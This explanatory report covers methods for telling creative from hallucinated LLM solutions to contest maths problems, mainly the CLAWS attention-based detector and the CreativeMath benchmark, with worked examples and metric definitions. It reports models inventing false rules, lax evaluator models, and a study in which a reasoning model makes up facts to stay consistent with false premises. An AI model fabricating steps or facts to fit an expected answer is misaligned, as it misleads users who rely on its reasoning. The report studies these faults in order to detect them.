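# Detecting creative and hallucinated reasoning in language model solutions without labels

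## The problem and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. When asked for a new way to solve a mathematical problem, it may return a correct method that differs from the known ones, a known method in different words, or something that reads like a proof but isn't one. Researchers call the new correct method creative and the failed argument hallucinated, though both terms need more precise definitions.

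Telling these apart by reading takes someone who knows the mathematics, and models write much faster than such people read. Some researchers therefore look for ways to sort solutions without human labels, using the numbers a model computes while it writes. The main example in this report is a South Korean detector presented in *CLAWS* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025). It sorted solutions to contest problems into typical, creative and hallucinated ones by measuring how much attention the model gave to each part of its prompt. *CLAWS* appeared as a poster at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

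### One problem, four solutions

Kim and colleagues illustrate their prompt with a problem that asks for the largest power of 2 that divides $13^4 - 11^4$. It was number 15 in the 2016 AMC 8, an American contest for middle-school pupils. *2016 AMC 8 Problems/Problem 15*, a page on the contest mathematics website Art of Problem Solving, lists four solutions. The most direct is to multiply everything out: $28{,}561 - 14{,}641 = 13{,}920 = 32 \times 435$. Since 435 is odd, the answer is 32, or $2^5$.

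The model's task is harder than finding 32. The prompt contains, in order, criteria for when two solutions count as different, the problem, two human-written reference solutions, and an instruction to write a solution distinct from both. Both references factor the expression as a difference of squares. Here are four responses a model might give.

Solution A uses the same method as the references, applying the difference of squares twice to get $(13^2+11^2)(13+11)(13-11) = 290 \cdot 24 \cdot 2$. The number 290 contains one factor of 2, 24 contains three and 2 contains one, for a total of five, so Solution A correctly answers $2^5 = 32$.

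Solution B uses a result that contest students know as the lifting-the-exponent lemma. Write $\nu_2(k)$ for the number of times 2 divides $k$, so that $\nu_2(24) = 3$. For odd $x$ and $y$ and an even exponent $n$, Art of Problem Solving's *Lifting the Exponent Lemma* gives

$$\nu_2(x^n - y^n) = \nu_2(n) - 1 + \nu_2(x-y) + \nu_2(x+y).$$

With 13, 11 and 4 this gives $2 - 1 + 1 + 3 = 5$, and so 32 again. Kim and colleagues report that an evaluator (a second language model that judges the first one's work) called a solution of this kind creative because the lemma is a completely different tool from factoring. "New" here means new relative to the two references in the prompt. Humans already know this approach, which is the third of the four solutions on the website's page for this problem.

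Solution C uses the same lemma but wrongly applies the formula for odd primes to 2. For an odd prime $p$ that divides $x - y$ but neither $x$ nor $y$, the formula is $\nu_p(x^n - y^n) = \nu_p(x-y) + \nu_p(n)$. With $p = 2$, it gives $1 + 2 = 3$, hence 8. The mistake is easy to make because the formula does hold for 2 whenever 4 divides $x - y$. Here $13 - 11 = 2$, so C also needs the terms $\nu_2(24) - 1 = 2$, which account for the two missing factors of 2.

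Solution D uses a false rule to get the correct answer, $2^5 = 32$, for $n = 4$. The rule is that if two odd numbers differ by 2, the largest power of 2 dividing the difference of their $n$-th powers is $2^{n+1}$. For $n = 2$ this gives 8, but $13^2 - 11^2 = 48$ is divisible by 16. The rule also fails for other pairs at $n = 4$. For example, $7^4 - 5^4 = 1{,}776 = 16 \times 111$, which is not divisible by 32.

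| Solution | Method | Answer | New relative to the references | Reasoning sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Difference of squares | 32 | No | Yes |
| B | Lifting the exponent, form for 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| C | Lifting the exponent, form for odd primes | 8 | Yes | No |
| D | Invented rule | 32 | Yes | No |

C and D are invented for illustration, but models do produce solutions like D to this same problem. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2024) prints two. Kim and colleagues built on that paper's prompt and dataset. The solution from Yi-1.5-34B reaches 16, repeats several times that this is the answer, and then concludes that the answer is 32. The solution from Gemini-1.5-Pro uses remainders. It states that $11^2$ leaves 5 on division by 32 (121 leaves 25), concludes that 32 does not divide the difference, and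 in the same sentence names 32 as the largest power of 2 that does.

Three evaluator models judged both solutions. All three rejected the Yi solution and passed the Gemini solution, first as correct and then as novel. They were asked whether the new solution leads to the same result as the references. The Gemini solution does if one looks only at its last line, but by that standard the Yi solution should have passed too. The evaluators apparently checked the reasoning in the Yi solution but not in the Gemini solution.

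A right answer is only weak evidence of sound reasoning in this set-up. The reference solutions in the prompt end in 32, so a model whose reasoning has gone wrong can still copy that answer.

### Why three classes

A hallucination detector normally has two classes, sound and unsound. A perfect one would keep A and B and remove C and D, but somebody looking for new methods would still have to separate B from A. Real detectors flag doubtful output, and an unfamiliar method may look doubtful even if it is valid. Filtering out everything doubtful can therefore remove B along with C and D, leaving only solutions like A. Kim and colleagues add a separate creative class for this reason, arguing that too much restriction may suppress creativity and leave repetitive output.

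Such a loss would barely change the usual error counts. Of the 1,414 test solutions that Kim and colleagues generated with the model DeepSeek-Math, 160 are labeled creative. A filter that discarded all 160 but handled every other solution correctly would still be right 89% of the time.

Whether reducing hallucination also reduces creativity seems to depend on the method. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) compared several techniques for reducing hallucination and found that some increased divergent creativity (the production of many different ideas) and others decreased it, while convergent creativity (arriving at one fitting answer) hardly changed. This is evidence that reducing hallucination doesn't automatically reduce creativity, but it applies only indirectly to filters, because these techniques change how a model generates text rather than filtering the text afterwards.

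### How a model writes a solution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. At each step, it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

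The token probability is the probability that the model gave to the token it actually wrote. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, write the probability of a whole answer $\mathbf{A}$ to a question $\mathbf{Q}$ as the product of these, where the question occupies positions 1 to $k$ and the answer the next $a$ positions:

$$P(\mathbf{A} \mid \mathbf{Q}) = \prod_{j=k+1}^{k+a} P(q_j \mid q_{<j}).$$

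Here $q_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $q_{<j}$ is everything before it. The product shrinks quickly as a solution gets longer. A solution of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Detectors therefore usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. A token probability measures how expected a token was in its context, not whether the sentence is true. For example, "by the lemma, $1 + 2 = 3$" may be very expected text.

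The model passes its input tokens through a stack of layers to produce probabilities. DeepSeek-Math-7B has 30 layers, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another of the models that Kim and colleagues used, has 28. After each layer, the model has a list of a few thousand numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The hidden state starts out as little more than a code for the token itself. Each layer adds information from the surrounding text, so the hidden state of "4" in solution B can come to reflect that this 4 is an exponent and is about to go into a formula.

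Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. Each layer has a number of attention heads working side by side. For the current token a head computes a vector called a query, $\mathbf{u}$, and for each token $i$ up to and including the current one it computes a key, $\mathbf{v}_i$. The attention weight on token $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

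where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger its weight. All the weights are positive and they add up to 1, so they are shares: while the model writes the 24 in solution B, one head might place 70% of its weight on the 13 and the 11 in the problem and spread the rest over the prompt. The head then collects information from all those tokens in proportion to the weights.

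For a 600-token prompt and a 400-token solution, one attention head in one layer produces 400 rows of weights, the last with 1,000 entries. Any detector that uses attention has to summarize these weights. CLAWS adds up the weights on each section of the prompt and on the solution itself. A single weight measures only how much the head took from a position, not what later layers did with that information.

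### White-box and black-box detectors

Reading a model's token probabilities, hidden states or attention weights requires the right kind of access to the model. A black-box detector uses only text. It might prompt the model to state its confidence, or sample several solutions to the same problem and check whether they agree. Sampling might well catch C, because its answer of 8 would differ from the 32 in the other solutions. A check that compared only the answers could not catch D.

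A white-box detector uses the model's internal quantities, but papers differ on which methods qualify. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey and comparison of hallucination detectors, counts measures of the model's own uncertainty as white-box, and so do Kim and colleagues. Li and colleagues call methods that use only probabilities "gray-box" and reserve "white-box" for methods that use internals such as hidden states and attention. By Li and colleagues' definition, three of the five white-box baselines that Kim and colleagues compared with CLAWS would be gray-box.

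The difference matters in practice because companies that sell access to a model commonly expose token probabilities but not its internal computations, as *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) points out. Reading attention typically requires running the model on one's own machines. That is one reason Kim and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are small by current standards.

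Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors from all three categories on 17 datasets under the same conditions. They found that richer access to the model raised the best attainable performance but did not guarantee a robust gain, so a detector that uses attention does not necessarily beat one that uses probabilities.

### How to score a detector

Suppose that a detector has sorted twenty solutions whose true classes are known:

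| True class | Sorted as hallucinated | Sorted as typical | Sorted as creative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Typical | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Creative | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |

Precision for a class is the share of the solutions the detector assigns to that class that belong to it. The detector classified six solutions as creative and two of them were, so its precision for the creative class is 33%. Recall is the share of the solutions in a class that the detector finds. It found two of the four creative solutions, so its recall for that class is 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. It is 40% for the creative class, 60% for the typical class and 80% for the hallucinated class.

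Macro F1 is the plain average of these three scores, 60%. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, which gives $(10 \cdot 80 + 6 \cdot 60 + 4 \cdot 40)/20 = 66\%$. It is higher here because the detector does best on the largest class. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that some papers use "macro F1" to mean the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall over classes, and that the two versions can differ by as much as 50 points.

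The other two common measures judge a ranking instead of a set of decisions. For example, a detector might give the four solutions suspicion scores of 0.9 for C, 0.7 for B, 0.4 for D and 0.1 for A, where C and D are the unsound ones. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each unsound solution, counting down from the highest score. Here those values are 1 out of 1 at C and 2 out of 3 at D, which average to 83%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unsound solution scores above a random sound one. C scores above both A and B, while D scores above only A, so the unsound solution ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs and the AUROC is 75%.

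Both figures depend on how D is classified. If D counts as sound because its answer is right, C is the only target left, and the same four scores give 100% on both measures.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. For AUROC, guessing scores 50%, whether there are two classes or three (scoring each class against the rest and averaging). For macro F1, suppose a guesser names class $i$ with probability $g_i$ when its true share is $s_i$. On a large set, the guesser's precision for that class will be $s_i$ and its recall $g_i$. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which never exceeds the ordinary mean, so it is at most $(s_i + g_i)/2$. These bounds add up to 1 over all $n$ classes, so macro F1 is at most $1/n$. As Opitz notes, a guesser reaches this maximum only by matching the true shares.

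| Measure | Guessing, two classes | Guessing, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | At most 50% | At most 33.3% |
| Weighted F1 | Depends on class shares | Depends on class shares |
| Average precision, averaged over classes | 50% | 33.3% |
| Average precision, one class | That class's share | That class's share |
| AUROC | 50% | 50% |

Weighted F1 can be misleading when most solutions have the same label. Kim and colleagues used the model OREAL to generate 1,119 solutions to problems from the AIME, a hard American math contest, and 911 of them carry the hallucinated label. A detector that labeled every solution "hallucinated" would score 73% on weighted F1 but 30% on macro F1.

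Average precision can also be misleading when there are only two classes. Kim and colleagues label theirs as a macro average, but it seems to be the average precision for the non-hallucinated class alone. In their two-class results for DeepSeek-Math, a baseline with an AUROC of exactly 50% has an average precision of 43.56%, which is also the share of solutions that are not hallucinated (616 of 1,414). The chance value would therefore change with every model and every set of problems.

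## What makes a solution creative

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both original and effective. This definition dates back to at least the 1950s, but researchers now mostly cite "The Standard Definition of Creativity", which Runco and Jaeger published in 2012. Minh Kim and Mark Runco report in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the 2012 article remains the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*.

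A mathematical solution is effective if it solves the problem by a sound argument. Of the four solutions to the problem about $13^4 - 11^4$, A (difference of squares) is effective but not original, while B (lifting the exponent) is effective and, at least compared with the two references, original. C and D are original in the same sense, but their reasoning is unsound.

Kim and Runco point out that turning the definition into a score is hard. If originality $O$ and effectiveness $E$ each run from 0 to 1, a plain average gives 0.5 both to D, which is original but unsound, and to A, which is sound but familiar. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, in its simplest form $O^w E^{1-w}$ with $w$ between 0 and 1, which is zero if either quantity is zero. Judging novelty only for solutions already judged correct has the same effect, and both Ye and colleagues and CLAWS, by Kim and colleagues,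 do this.

Whether an idea is original depends on what it is compared with. In *Creativity in a nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two cases. An idea is P-creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, however many people had it before. A P-creative idea is also H-creative if, so far as we know, nobody has had it before. Boden thinks historians care about H-creativity, while anyone who wants to understand how a mind comes up with ideas should study P-creativity.

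A pupil who works out the lifting-the-exponent lemma independently is P-creative. A model that writes solution B probably isn't even P-creative, because the lemma appears on public websites and very likely in the model's training data. B still counts as creative in the CLAWS scheme, so the scheme must use a third standard, which comes from how researchers test for creativity in mathematics.

### Asking for another solution

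Mathematics educators measure creativity with multiple-solution tasks, in which a pupil solves one problem in several ways, for example once with algebra and once with geometry. In *Exploring Mathematical Creativity Using Multiple Solution Tasks*, Roza Leikin proposed using these tasks to observe creativity in school students. In *Using Multiple Solution Tasks for the Evaluation of Students' Problem-Solving Performance*, Levav-Waynberg and Leikin scored geometry knowledge by how correct and connected the solutions were, and creativity by combining fluency, flexibility and originality.

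Fluency is usually the number of solutions a pupil gives, flexibility the number of different kinds of solution, and originality how rare a solution is among the pupil's peers. For example, a pupil might find the power of 2 in $13^4 - 11^4$ by factoring twice, by factoring once and then multiplying, and by computing both fourth powers. The pupil's fluency is three, and their flexibility is two if the two factorings count as one kind, which is a judgement call. *Evaluating the potential of tasks to occasion mathematical creativity* showed how complicated such decisions get, using fifth-grade pupils' work on three tasks.

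CreativeMath, a test for language models by Ye and colleagues, has a similar design, but the model is given $k$ known solutions and has to write one more instead of producing the whole list. Ye and colleagues collected 6,469 problems and 14,223 human solutions from Art of Problem Solving, covering eight contests from the AMC 8 to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their experiment used 400 of these problems, 50 from each contest, with 605 solutions in total. A problem with $n$ solutions produced $n$ prompts. The first prompt contained one solution, the second contained two, and so on, in the order users had posted them.

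Three evaluator models judged each new solution. If all three accepted it as correct, they voted on its novelty, first making a coarse judgement by comparing it with the $k$ solutions in the prompt. If a majority found it novel, they made a finer judgement by comparing it with the $n-k$ solutions left out of the prompt. Ye and colleagues call such a solution "novel-known" if it resembles one of those left out and "novel-unknown" if it resembles none of them.

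The label depends heavily on $k$, the number of references in the prompt. B matches the website's third solution, so it is novel-known when the prompt includes two references but not novel when it includes three.

Ye and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier and long since overtaken. Five of them show the spread, with MATH, a standard benchmark of competition problems, for comparison:

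| Model | Correct | Correct and novel | Novel share of correct solutions | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69.9% | 66.9% | 95.8% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 58.8% | 48.8% | 82.9% | 50.4% |
| Claude-3-Opus | 59.8% | 44.6% | 74.6% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 30.1% | 49.5% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 38.4% | 12.6% | 32.8% | 51.7% |

GPT-4o was the best of the ten models on MATH, but only half of its correct solutions differed from the references. Solving problems and finding alternative solutions therefore seem to be different skills, although some of the gap may reflect how closely each model followed the instruction to write something new. DeepSeek-Math, which CLAWS later used, did badly on novelty here.

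Ye and colleagues have only weak evidence for their suggestion that hard problems push models towards creativity. They report that the novel share of correct solutions rises with difficulty, from 55% on the AMC 8 to 83% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The rise comes entirely from the three olympiads, where most problems ask for a proof. The five contests with short answers all lie between 54% and 63%, with no clear trend. The evaluators only had to compare results, and the result of a proof is already in the problem statement, so an unusual but broken proof could easily pass as correct and novel.

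About 95% of novel solutions were also novel-unknown, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that models can go beyond existing human knowledge. But 400 of the 605 prompts, one for each problem, include all the human solutions collected for that problem, so any novel solution to them is automatically novel-unknown. The published percentages imply that Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote 405 novel solutions, roughly 130 of them in response to prompts that left out at least one human solution. Nine of these matched a missing solution. More than 90% therefore went unmatched even where a match was possible, but in most of those cases only one solution was missing. The human solutions also come from a short list on one website, so a solution absent from that list may still be known to people.

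### Five criteria and four hard cases

Deciding whether two solutions differ requires some criteria. Ye and colleagues agreed on five with several mathematicians, and the CLAWS team put the same five at the start of its prompt. Two solutions can count as different if

1. their methods are fundamentally different, such as algebra and geometry;
2. their intermediate steps vary significantly, even if the result is the same;
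3. they rely on different assumptions or conditions;
4. one applies to a broader class of problems than the other;
5. one is significantly simpler or more complex than the other.

Meeting one criterion can be enough for a solution to count as creative. The last two criteria count differences in either direction, so a solution can qualify by being less general or more complicated than the references.

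Below, we judge four candidate solutions to the worked problem against two reference solutions, both of which factor the expression. The verdicts are our interpretation of the criteria, and an evaluator might disagree with some of them.

| Candidate | Method | Steps | Assumptions | Generality | Simplicity or complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer rewrite of A | No | Arguably | No | No | Yes |
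| Direct multiplication | Yes | Yes | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Expansion around 12 | Yes | Yes | No | Arguably | No |
| Solution D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rewrite pads out solution A. It proves the difference-of-squares identity by multiplying out the brackets, then halves 290, 24 and 2 until each is odd and writes down every quotient. The mathematics is the same but the text is three times as long, which is arguably enough for the fifth criterion. The rewrite is hardly new, and *Précis of The creative mind* (Boden, 2010) distinguishes even "merely new" ideas from creative ones.

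Many people would probably try direct multiplication first. It counts as different only because neither reference uses it, and such gaps are probably common in the CLAWS data, since Kim and colleagues showed at most two references per problem in their test sets.

The expansion around 12 uses the fact that 13 and 11 are $12+1$ and $12-1$. In the difference of their fourth powers, the even powers of $x$ cancel:

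$$(x+1)^4 - (x-1)^4 = 8x^3 + 8x = 8x(x^2+1).$$

For $x = 12$ this is $96 \times 145$. Since 145 is odd and $96 = 32 \times 3$, the answer is 32. Suppose few contestants think of this method, but it appeared in a single forum post in a model's training data, and the model now reproduces it from memory. The five criteria don't cover where a method came from, so a recalled method gets the same label as an invented one.

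Solution D meets every criterion. Its invented rule is a different method with different steps, it rests on an assumption that the references don't make, it claims to cover every exponent, and it takes one line. The formula above shows that D gets the right answer by luck, since $8x$ contains five factors of 2 only because 12 contains two. For 7 and 5 the midpoint is 6, which contains only one, and D's rule fails. The criteria measure only difference from the references, not correctness. A false rule can easily differ in more ways than a true one, because it doesn't have to be correct. Only the separate correctness check can remove D, so the creative class is only as reliable as the evaluators who do that check.

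### Four yardsticks of novelty

Whether the hard cases count as new depends on what they are compared with. The references in the prompt are the easiest comparison, because an evaluator needs only the texts. If the references are two factoring solutions, then B, direct multiplication and the expansion around 12 are all new.

A second option is to compare a solution with the model's usual output. One could ask the same model for a solution a hundred times, without showing it any references, and count how often it uses each method. If it factors ninety times and expands around 12 once, the expansion is unusual for that model. If it lifts the exponent nearly every time, B is its routine answer. This is one way to apply Boden's "new to the person who comes up with it" to a program that has no memory of its earlier runs. Using token probabilities as an approximation takes less computation, but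 they depend on a solution's wording as well as its method.

"New to its maker" can also mean that a method was absent from the model's training data. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) computes the share of $n$-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) in a text that don't occur in the model's training corpora, then takes the harmonic mean of that share and a quality score from an evaluator model. A text with 80% unseen $n$-grams and a quality of 0.2 scores 0.32. This measure would work badly for contest problems, because a routine calculation with unusual numbers contains many unseen $n$-grams. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares meaning instead of wording to try to avoid this problem, again using the entire pretraining corpus. Both methods require access to that corpus, which many developers don't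 publish.

The training data also affects how to interpret results on CreativeMath. Its solutions come from a public website, so a model may have memorised the ones that a prompt leaves out and be recalling them when it gives a "novel-known" solution.

The most demanding standard is novelty relative to all human knowledge, which corresponds to H-creativity. Applying it takes specialists. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) describes an AI agent that generated 665 research problems in differential geometry. The paper reports that human checks found many of them to be unknown to experts and worth studying. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with two references, though a problem unknown to the experts consulted may still be known to someone else.

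Even this measure covers only novelty, and mathematicians make several kinds of new things. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that new axioms, concepts and conjectures come from more than one creative mechanism, and that any claim about a system's mathematical ability should specify which mechanism it is about. Finding another way to reach a known contest answer is a narrow case of mathematical creativity by any measure.

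### How well creativity measures work

The choice of standard for judging creativity would matter less if an automatic measure tracked creativity reliably. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four measures by comparing creative and uncreative sets in three fields. For writing, they compared 150 film synopses by people with 150 by language models. For problem-solving, they compared 573 unconventional uses of everyday objects with conventional counterparts written by models. For research, they compared 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, after matching the papers on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation.

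One of the measures was perplexity, which is higher the less probable a model finds a text, and which is also one of the baselines in the CLAWS comparison. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text consists of word sequences absent from a large web corpus. The template rate is the share of texts that contain a common grammatical pattern, so a lower rate should mean more creativity. The last measure was a rating by a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each cell gives the creative set first:

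| Measure | Writing | Problem-solving | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Template rate | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| Rating by a model | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

Perplexity barely separates the sets in any field, and in two of the three fields the uncreative set has the higher average. The Creativity Index works for writing but not for the other two fields, and its success in writing depends on which sequence lengths it uses. With one reference corpus, the gap between human and machine synopses is 0.22 when the index uses only five-word sequences and 0.09 when it averages over lengths from five to eleven.

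The model's ratings are less reliable for individual cases than their averages suggest. Lu and colleagues counted a synopsis as creative only if the model rated both its logic and its originality at least 4 out of 5, and this rule identified 3 of the 150 human synopses as creative. In problem-solving, asking whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional produced contradictory verdicts on about 20% of the solutions.

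The sets are only rough proxies for creativity, since a rejected paper may be original and a person can write a dull synopsis. When annotators picked the more creative item from random pairs, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time, so no measure could have matched both the labels and human judgement perfectly. None of the three fields is mathematics. The perplexity result is still relevant to detecting creative solutions, because it suggests that improbable wording is a poor sign of an original idea.

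In *CreativityPrism* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, June 2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues compared measures by checking whether models that did well on one also did well on the others. They ran 17 models on eight tasks, including CreativeMath, and computed 17 metrics, which they sorted into quality, novelty and diversity (how much a model's answers vary).

The quality metrics mostly agreed with one another, as did the diversity metrics, but the novelty metrics had little to do with one another. For example, the correlation between a metric of surprise in short stories and a metric of how far a program departs from existing solutions was −0.25. With only 17 models, a value that small is compatible with no relationship, so it isn't evidence that the two kinds of novelty conflict, though it does count against treating them as the same thing. Hou and colleagues explain the pattern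 by saying that novelty is always relative to something, and that the comparison differs from task to task. They recommend testing all of the metrics and choosing the relevant ones for a given purpose.

### Is novelty relative to references too cheap?

The CLAWS scheme judges creativity only against the references shown, and both the hard cases and the label counts suggest that this standard is easy to meet. On problems from the AHSME and AJHSME, older American school contests, DeepSeek-Math wrote 1,187 solutions that both evaluators accepted as correct, and 424 of them (36%) were labeled creative. It is hard to believe that so many correct solutions to routine contest problems are creative in the ordinary sense.

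The case for the scheme is mostly practical. Kim and colleagues needed labels for thousands of solutions from each of five models, and no team of mathematicians could have searched the literature for every one. An evaluator model can compare a solution with two given texts in seconds, and anyone with the same texts can repeat the comparison. For some purposes, it is also the right comparison. For example, a teacher who has two solutions and wants a third doesn't care whether it has already appeared online.

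This is a good argument for comparing solutions with references, but it doesn't justify using only two. Kim and colleagues kept their prompts under 2,048 tokens, presumably to suit the small models that wrote the solutions. The evaluators were much larger models and could have read every human solution on the website, as the finer judgement in CreativeMath requires. That would have moved direct multiplication and solution B into the typical class with little extra computation. The evaluators would still have missed methods recalled from elsewhere, so the creative label would still mean that a solution differs from particular texts, and a detector that predicts the label well would be predicting that difference.

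## What makes a solution hallucinated

Keeping solution D out of the creative class requires a correctness check. Researchers use "hallucination" for several different faults, so it isn't obvious what the check should catch.

In their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) define hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or that outside evidence doesn't support. They distinguish it from creativity because neither the designer nor the user intends it, and because it violates accuracy, which creativity doesn't have to do. Intention doesn't help much with contest problems, since the same prompt can produce B on one run and D on the next, and the user wants the same thing both times. That leaves accuracy, and a solution can be inaccurate in several ways.

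### Four faults with one name

The simplest fault is a false statement of fact. Alansari and Luqman distinguish contradicting a known fact, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, from fabrication, such as naming the first person to travel to Mars. "Fabricated" describes the Mars traveller better than the Jeddah answer, because Jeddah exists and the model has probably confused it with Riyadh. Similarly, D relies on a rule that no textbook contains, while C relies on a real theorem that doesn't cover the prime 2.

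Researchers define hallucination differently for tasks such as summarizing, where they compare a model's output with a source document. Output that contradicts the source is an "intrinsic" hallucination, and output that adds something to it is an "extrinsic" one, even if the addition is true. This test doesn't work for new solutions. The source would be the prompt, which doesn't mention the lifting-the-exponent lemma, so B would count as an extrinsic hallucination for doing what the prompt asked. Alansari and Luqman also count failures to follow instructions as hallucinations, which would include A because it repeats the references' method, although neither A nor B contains anything fabricated.

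A reasoning step can also be invalid even if every statement in it is true. For example, "32 divides the difference, so 32 is the largest power of 2 that divides it" joins two true statements about $13^4 - 11^4$, but the connection is invented because the second doesn't follow from the first. "Fabricated" fits if it means any step, rule or fact presented as valid when it isn't, whether or not the final answer is right. This broad meaning is the most useful one for reasoning, and it covers both C and D.

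The last kind of error is a slip of arithmetic. Suppose a model computes both fourth powers correctly but gets 13,820 instead of 13,920 when it subtracts. Since $13{,}820 = 4 \times 3{,}455$, it answers 4. Taken literally, the broad meaning of "fabricated" includes this error, but the word suggests invention, and the model has invented nothing. Changing one digit and redoing the last line repairs the solution, whereas D needs a different rule. Surveys don't always treat slips as a separate category. Alansari and Luqman's example of a logical inconsistency is $5 + 5 \times 5 = 50$, which comes from adding before multiplying.

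Human graders can distinguish hallucinations from other faults. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri et al., 2025), seven evaluators sorted the faults in solutions to olympiad problems into six kinds. Mahdavi and colleagues equate hallucination with "inventing wrong facts", which means citing theorems, definitions or facts that don't exist. "Calculation mistakes" are a separate kind. The other four are generalizing from a few examples, proposing a method without justifying it, assuming the conclusion, and finding an answer by trial and error without explaining why no other answer would work.

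Inventing wrong facts was the most frequent fault in four of the five models and the second most frequent in the fifth. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of model-written proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, also found mostly flawed logic and unjustified steps, while algebra and arithmetic were generally strong. Both studies tested leading models of early 2025. Slips are probably more common in the small models that Kim and colleagues used for CLAWS.

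### How an error spreads

A false step in a solution usually affects everything after it, whereas a false date in a biography may have no effect on the next sentence. Once C has written $1 + 2 = 3$, its answer of 8 follows correctly. A model might then check the answer by dividing 13,920 by 8, which gives the whole number 1,740. This correct calculation seems to confirm the answer, but it shows only that 8 divides the difference. Since 1,740 is even, 16 also divides the difference, so the answer is wrong.

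Many newer models write a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they return to earlier claims and question them. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (not the team that tested the creativity measures), studied what happens to false claims in such chains. They asked the model DeepSeek-R1 about the documents that define internet standards, because these form a closed set of texts in which anyone can look up the answers. Their dataset contains 1,515 questions with five answers each:

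| Group | Questions | What the five answers had to show | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, true premises | Fixed templates, such as a document's publication date | At least four wrong, and consistent with one another | 439 of 702 |
| Control, true premises | Open "why" questions | All five right and consistent | 500 of 540 |
| Hallucinated, false premises | "Why" questions with three planted errors | At least four fail to correct all three errors | 484 of 863 |
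| Control, false premises | The same | All five correct all three errors | 92 of 863 |

When a question's premises were true, the reasoning chains behind wrong answers were longer than those behind right ones, averaging 53 claims against 37. They also contained about twice as many explicit reflections (9.3 against 4.4) and signs of hesitation such as "but wait" (28 against 13). Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies hallucination, because the model often returns to a doubtful claim and restates it more confidently without finding new support. When the premises were false, the model corrected or rejected about three-quarters of the planted errors, but it sometimes recognized an error and then made up further facts to keep its answer consistent with the question.

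Lu and colleagues also edited the chains at one of three points and let the model continue from there. Early edits had more effect than late ones. The model accepted 72% of the edits made to hallucinated chains, but the hallucination was reversed in only 22.5% of cases.

The editing experiment is better evidence that errors persist than the comparison of reflection rates, because it tests what happens after the chain is changed. In the comparison, the wrong answers came from template questions and the right ones from "why" questions, so the type of question may explain some of the extra hesitation. A hard question could also cause both the hesitation and the error. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings on misplaced confidence come from reading the chains, not from measuring confidence.

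It is also unclear how much of this applies to mathematics. Longer reasoning won't recover a forgotten publication date, but a model can check the answer 8 by dividing once more and find that 16 works too. The CLAWS solutions, at under 1,024 tokens, are also shorter than the chains behind wrong answers to template questions, which averaged 1,409. The tendency to agree with the prompt seems more likely to carry over. In CLAWS, it could lead a model whose argument is failing to adopt the references' answer, for example by inventing a rule like D's.

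### The answer and the reasoning

Whether an answer is right and whether the reasoning behind it is sound are different questions:

| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | A, B | D |
| Answer wrong | None | C, the subtraction slip |

The lower-left cell is empty because a sound argument leads to a true conclusion. In practice a solution can still end up there if the answer key is wrong.

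Checking only the final answer separates the two rows but not the columns. It rejects both C, which misuses a theorem, and the slip, which gets a digit wrong. It also accepts D along with A and B, and a novelty check would then label D creative.

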